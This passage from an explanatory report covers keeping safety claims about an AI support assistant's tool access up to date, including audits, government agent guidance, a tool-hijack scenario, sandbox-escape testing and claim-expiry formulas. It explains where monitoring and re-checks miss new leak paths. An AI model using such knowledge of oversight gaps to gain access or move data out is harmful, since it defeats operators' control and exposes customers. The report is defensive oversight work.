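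| Behavioural probes | Changed answers to the test calls | Untested inputs, hidden side effects and new optional inputs | No, because the first recording is the standard |
| Comparison with a specification | Changed settings on resources that the file covers | Resources that somebody created outside the file | Yes, if the file describes a deployment with no path to harm |
| Logs | Paths that something has used | Open paths that nothing has used yet | Yes, once something uses the path |
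| Boundary tests | Open paths among those the operator tries | Every other path, account and moment | Yes, for the paths the operator tries |

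## Who has to re-check a claim, and what triggers it?

An alert about a changed tool helps only if it reaches someone who knows which claims depend on that tool. The person who wrote "the assistant cannot move money" may work in a compliance team, while at least five other parties can make that claim false.

| Who makes the change | Example | Who usually hears about it | Why the claim's author may not |
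|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Switches on web browsing by default | Customers who read the release notes | The notes may go to whoever manages the subscription |
| Operator's product team | Connects a payment tool | The staff who administer the tools | Those staff may not know that a claim depends on the tool list |
| User | Links a personal mailbox | The user and the mail provider | The operator's list of integrations may stay the same |
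| Tool publisher | Adds a destination address to an existing tool | Applications that subscribed to change notices | The notice goes to a program and doesn't describe the change |
| Infrastructure team | Opens a network route in an emergency | The engineer, and anyone who reads the cloud provider's audit log | People reading the log may not have the claim in mind |

Any of these parties can make the claim false without knowing it exists. The operator can require its own product and infrastructure teams to report changes. It usually can't require this of suppliers and publishers, so it has to look for their changes itself or prevent them from taking effect.

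The operator is still the best party to be responsible for the claim, even if it can't inspect the model's weights, because only the operator can see which model and tools are used together. The model's supplier doesn't know which tools the retailer has connected, and a tool's publisher doesn't know which other tools the assistant uses.

### Rules that researchers have proposed

Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2023 that any decision to expand an AI system's affordances should go through an audit before the change is made, including a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. Such decisions include adding a plugin, changing a guardrail and offering the system to more people. They would also audit changes to a retrieval database. A developer can audit a fixed database once, but one that grows while the system runs needs constant auditing. An assistant's memory grows in this way, so applying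 their rule to it would take a lot of work.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish deployment audits, which look for excessive access that somebody intends to grant, from security audits, which look for access that nobody meant to grant. A deployment audit needs a proposal to examine. The retailer's product team makes one when it asks for a payment tool, but a publisher who adds an input to an existing tool doesn't ask the retailer for anything, so that change would fall to a security audit. Sharkey and colleagues want security assessments to be ongoing but set no interval. They also leave open who should do the auditing, although they want both company staff and outsiders to have the power to do it.

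Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. They would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor configuration drift continuously.

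They also want the auditors to be independent of the company. An outside auditor could hardly approve every change to a large deployment, so the company's own programs would probably have to do the continuous checking, with the auditor periodically testing whether they work. Outsiders would still be relying partly on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues think that audits able to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

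In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes a program that compares safety claims with the company's policy before a release, then allows or blocks the release. Each claim is a structured record with six parts: an identifier, a description, a measure, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence includes a hash of the exact model or dataset tested.

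The linked records form what Zhao calls a "living" safety case, which changes with the system. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* had called for further research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Zhao's answer is to record which claims depend on which components. When a component changes, the program re-checks only the claims that depend on it.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from 8,000 documents, which have a factual accuracy score of 0.95. The company adds 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80, and the program calculates a new score:

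(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

Some weeks after release, monitoring shows that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the program alerts an engineer. The rate is also above 4%, so the program restores the previous version. These figures are invented. The paper's abstract describes blocking non-compliant releases, but the example ends with an alert and a rollback after users have seen the errors.

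The method would need changes before it could handle affordance claims. Zhao suggests giving a pair of models that work together the lower of their two scores. But each of the six additions to the retailer's support assistant passed its own review, so the lowest result was still a pass even though the assistant had six leak paths.

Links between claims and components can also miss newly added tools. "The assistant cannot send data out" is true because the assistant has no tool that can send data out. A newly added parcel tool has no recorded link to that claim, so a program that followed links from the tool would find nothing to re-check. The retailer could fix this by linking the claim to the complete list of tools, so that any addition would trigger a re-check. A rollback can also miss changes, because restoring the retailer's previous release wouldn't undo a publisher's change to a remote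 tool or disconnect an employee's mailbox.

Companies will sometimes postpone a re-check and keep the system running. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) treats the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs as a debt, measured by the cost of closing them. The paper proposes a register of "debt cards" that link safety claims to their evidence and to the organisation's decisions. An overdue re-check would fit well on such a card, which could also name the person who agreed to the delay.

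The paper warns that closing some gaps may require solving open scientific problems. Proving that a model lacks an ability may be one of those problems, but an overdue network test takes only somebody's time, so a company has less excuse for postponing it. The paper also points out that the harm falls largely on third parties, such as customers whose data leaks. The product manager who wants to avoid an interruption therefore shouldn't be the one who approves postponing the test.

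### What official guidance and companies ask for

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), describes an imaginary company that checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the requests came from a trusted agent.

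To prevent this, the agencies recommend several kinds of re-checking:

- Restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and verify these "regularly".
- Compare the register of approved agents with the agents actually running "periodically".
- Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them "regularly" for drift.
- Check an agent's authority at every request, so that nobody can exploit an old approval.
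- Set an expiry time on any authority that an agent delegates.

The agencies don't define "regularly" or "periodically", so an organisation that checked once a year could say it was following the advice. The last two recommendations are stronger because they don't depend on anyone choosing an interval.

The division of responsibility also leaves a gap. The agencies direct their advice on approved tools mainly to developers and vendors, and their advice on auditing privileges mainly to vendors and operators. A company that buys an agent might assume that its vendor re-checks the tools, while the vendor may not know which tools the company has added. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's support assistant probably already exceeds that limit, because it reads private customer records.

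More general security advice sometimes does set an interval. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (July 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to identify all their internet-facing services daily and remove the unnecessary ones. This daily check would reveal a tool server exposed to the internet, but might not reveal an assistant that had gained outbound internet access.

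Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code re-assess their safety framework (their procedures for managing severe risks) at least every 12 months after releasing a model. They re-assess it sooner if they have grounds to think that something has materially undermined it, such as a serious incident or a safeguard that has become much less effective.

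Signatories also monitor released models, including their affordances, to decide whether to update each model's safety report. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories repeat the risk assessment before any update. Each report has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold. The company therefore has to work out in advance what would invalidate its argument, which is close to what an affordance claim needs.

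The code applies to model developers, so it wouldn't make the retailer re-check its assistant. It is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It said testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Anthropic follows the same practices internally, but they do not apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards.

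Under this rule, no claim of isolation is older than the evaluation that relies on it. But some evaluations involve thousands of runs, and somebody could open a connection halfway through. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to monitor network activity continuously and stop any exercise that goes outside its limits.

Anthropic publishes reports much less often. Its first two Risk Reports came out in February and August 2026, with an update on alignment risk in April. The table compares the fixed intervals with the rates used earlier. The third column assumes that ten servers chosen at random from the MCP registry change independently, and the last column uses the invented rate of one path-opening change every 200 days.

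| Check | Interval | Chance that none of the ten server records has changed | Chance that a claim is still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of internet-facing services | 1 day | 86% | 99.5% |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | About 6 months | Below 12% | About 40% |
| Framework assessment under the EU code | Up to 12 months | Below 12% | 16% |

The 12% comes from the registry's 89-day figure (0.809^10), since the study didn't run for longer. A long interval may be reasonable for reviewing a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its tools. But a safety case that relied on a yearly or six-monthly review to renew its affordance claims would probably contain outdated claims for much of the time between reviews.

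### Would reviewing every change stop useful work?

Re-checking is manageable for a small deployment. About 1.465% of the registry's records change each day, so an assistant that relies on ten servers would see about 4.4 changes a month. At 20 minutes per review, those would take about an hour and a half. A company with 1,000 servers would see about 15 changes a day, which would take nearly five hours to review. These estimates exclude time spent checking linked accounts, network rules and new features from the model's supplier.

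By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to those in production use for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required each one to pass review again before it could return to training. Some reviewers had also dismissed real problems as false alarms. These environments were for training, not deployment, but the episode suggests that too little review can also interrupt work.

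An operator can reduce the number of reviews by sorting changes by the harm they could do. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact ones. The same approach could work for configuration changes. A claim that no path exists wouldn't need a new review when a publisher rewrites only a tool's title or description. Reviewers could then have skipped about 40% of the tool changes that Ameur and colleagues found.

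Reviewers can assign a change to the wrong tier if they consider it in isolation. They might have put the retailer's parcel tool in the lowest tier because it had no access to customer records. In the agencies' procurement example, the attacker also got in through a low-risk tool. The tier should depend on which claims the change could make false in that deployment. If an assistant reads both private data and text from strangers, any new outward channel needs a full review, however harmless the tool looks.

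Another option is to approve some changes in advance, within stated bounds. The retailer could let the courier update its parcel tool at any time, as long as the tool can contact only the courier's website. Something other than the tool, such as a network rule, has to enforce this bound. The claim that data can go only to the courier then depends on the network rule, so the retailer can test that rule every hour instead of studying each update.

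Removing a tool or narrowing a credential can usually go ahead without review too, but removing a safeguard needs one.

Two changes that are each within their bounds can still be dangerous together. Suppose the retailer pre-approves web tools for assistants with no private data, and private data for assistants with no web tools. If two teams each make one of these changes to the same assistant on the same morning, each could check the rules before the other's change takes effect, and the assistant would end up with both web tools and private data. The retailer can avoid this by setting a bound for the whole deployment, such as "no outward connections except to the courier", or by processing changes one at a time.

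Expiry dates work badly as the only trigger for re-checking a claim, since nearly all the outdated verdicts in Bharti's study had not yet reached their deadline. They are better used to limit how long a change can go unnoticed.

The earlier model of shelf life gives a way to choose the date. If a check has a probability q of missing an existing path, and unnoticed path-opening changes arrive at a rate of λ per day, the claim stays above a required confidence p for

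ln((1 − q)/p) / λ days.

With q = 2%, p = 95% and one unnoticed path-opening change every 200 days, the claim should expire after about six days. If alerts immediately catch four out of five such changes, only one goes unnoticed every 1,000 days, and the claim can last about 31 days. An operator without these alerts therefore has to repeat the full check about five times as often.

The date also needs a consequence, because a busy team can ignore a reminder email. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and an operator could similarly remove access when the claim it depends on expires. The assistant may then stop working because a reviewer is on holiday, so the owner needs an early warning and a deputy.

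### Wording for a dated claim

The table shows how the retailer could word its claim, using the 31-day period from the example above.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Customers who have logged in cannot use the support assistant to send money out of the company or redirect an order. |
| Configuration | Inventory version 47, identified by its hash. It lists the model version, both tools with their full definitions, the assistant's account, the network rules and the memory setting (off). |
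| Last check | 1 December 2026, 09:00. The live settings matched the inventory. A test refund, a test address change and a request to an outside web page all failed, and the control requests succeeded. |
| Events that void the claim | Somebody adds a tool, credential or network route, or changes an existing one outside the approved bounds. A customer gains the ability to link an account. Somebody turns memory on. The supplier changes the model or a default setting. A scheduled check fails or doesn't run. |
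| Expiry | 1 January 2027, 09:00, unless one of these events voids the claim earlier. |
| Owner | The head of payments risk, or a named deputy. |
| If the claim lapses | The assistant loses access to order records until the owner renews the claim. |

This wording belongs in the safety case, which needs the word "cannot". In the assistant's instructions, the retailer should instead follow Anthropic's advice to testers and phrase each limit as an instruction, such as "You should not issue refunds".

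The owner also needs a way to learn about each kind of change. The product team's release process can require the owner's signature before a new tool is added. An alert can go out when the infrastructure team changes the relevant network rules, and comparing hashes before each use catches a publisher's new definition. The retailer can block customers from linking accounts. It can also request a fixed version of the model, test for unannounced swaps and assign someone to read the supplier's release notes.

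The list of voiding events will still leave out anything its author didn't think of, as Anthropic's February report left out its human feedback platforms. Repeating the same tests at renewal would miss the same things, so the owner should sometimes ask someone who didn't write the claim to look for other ways to move money.
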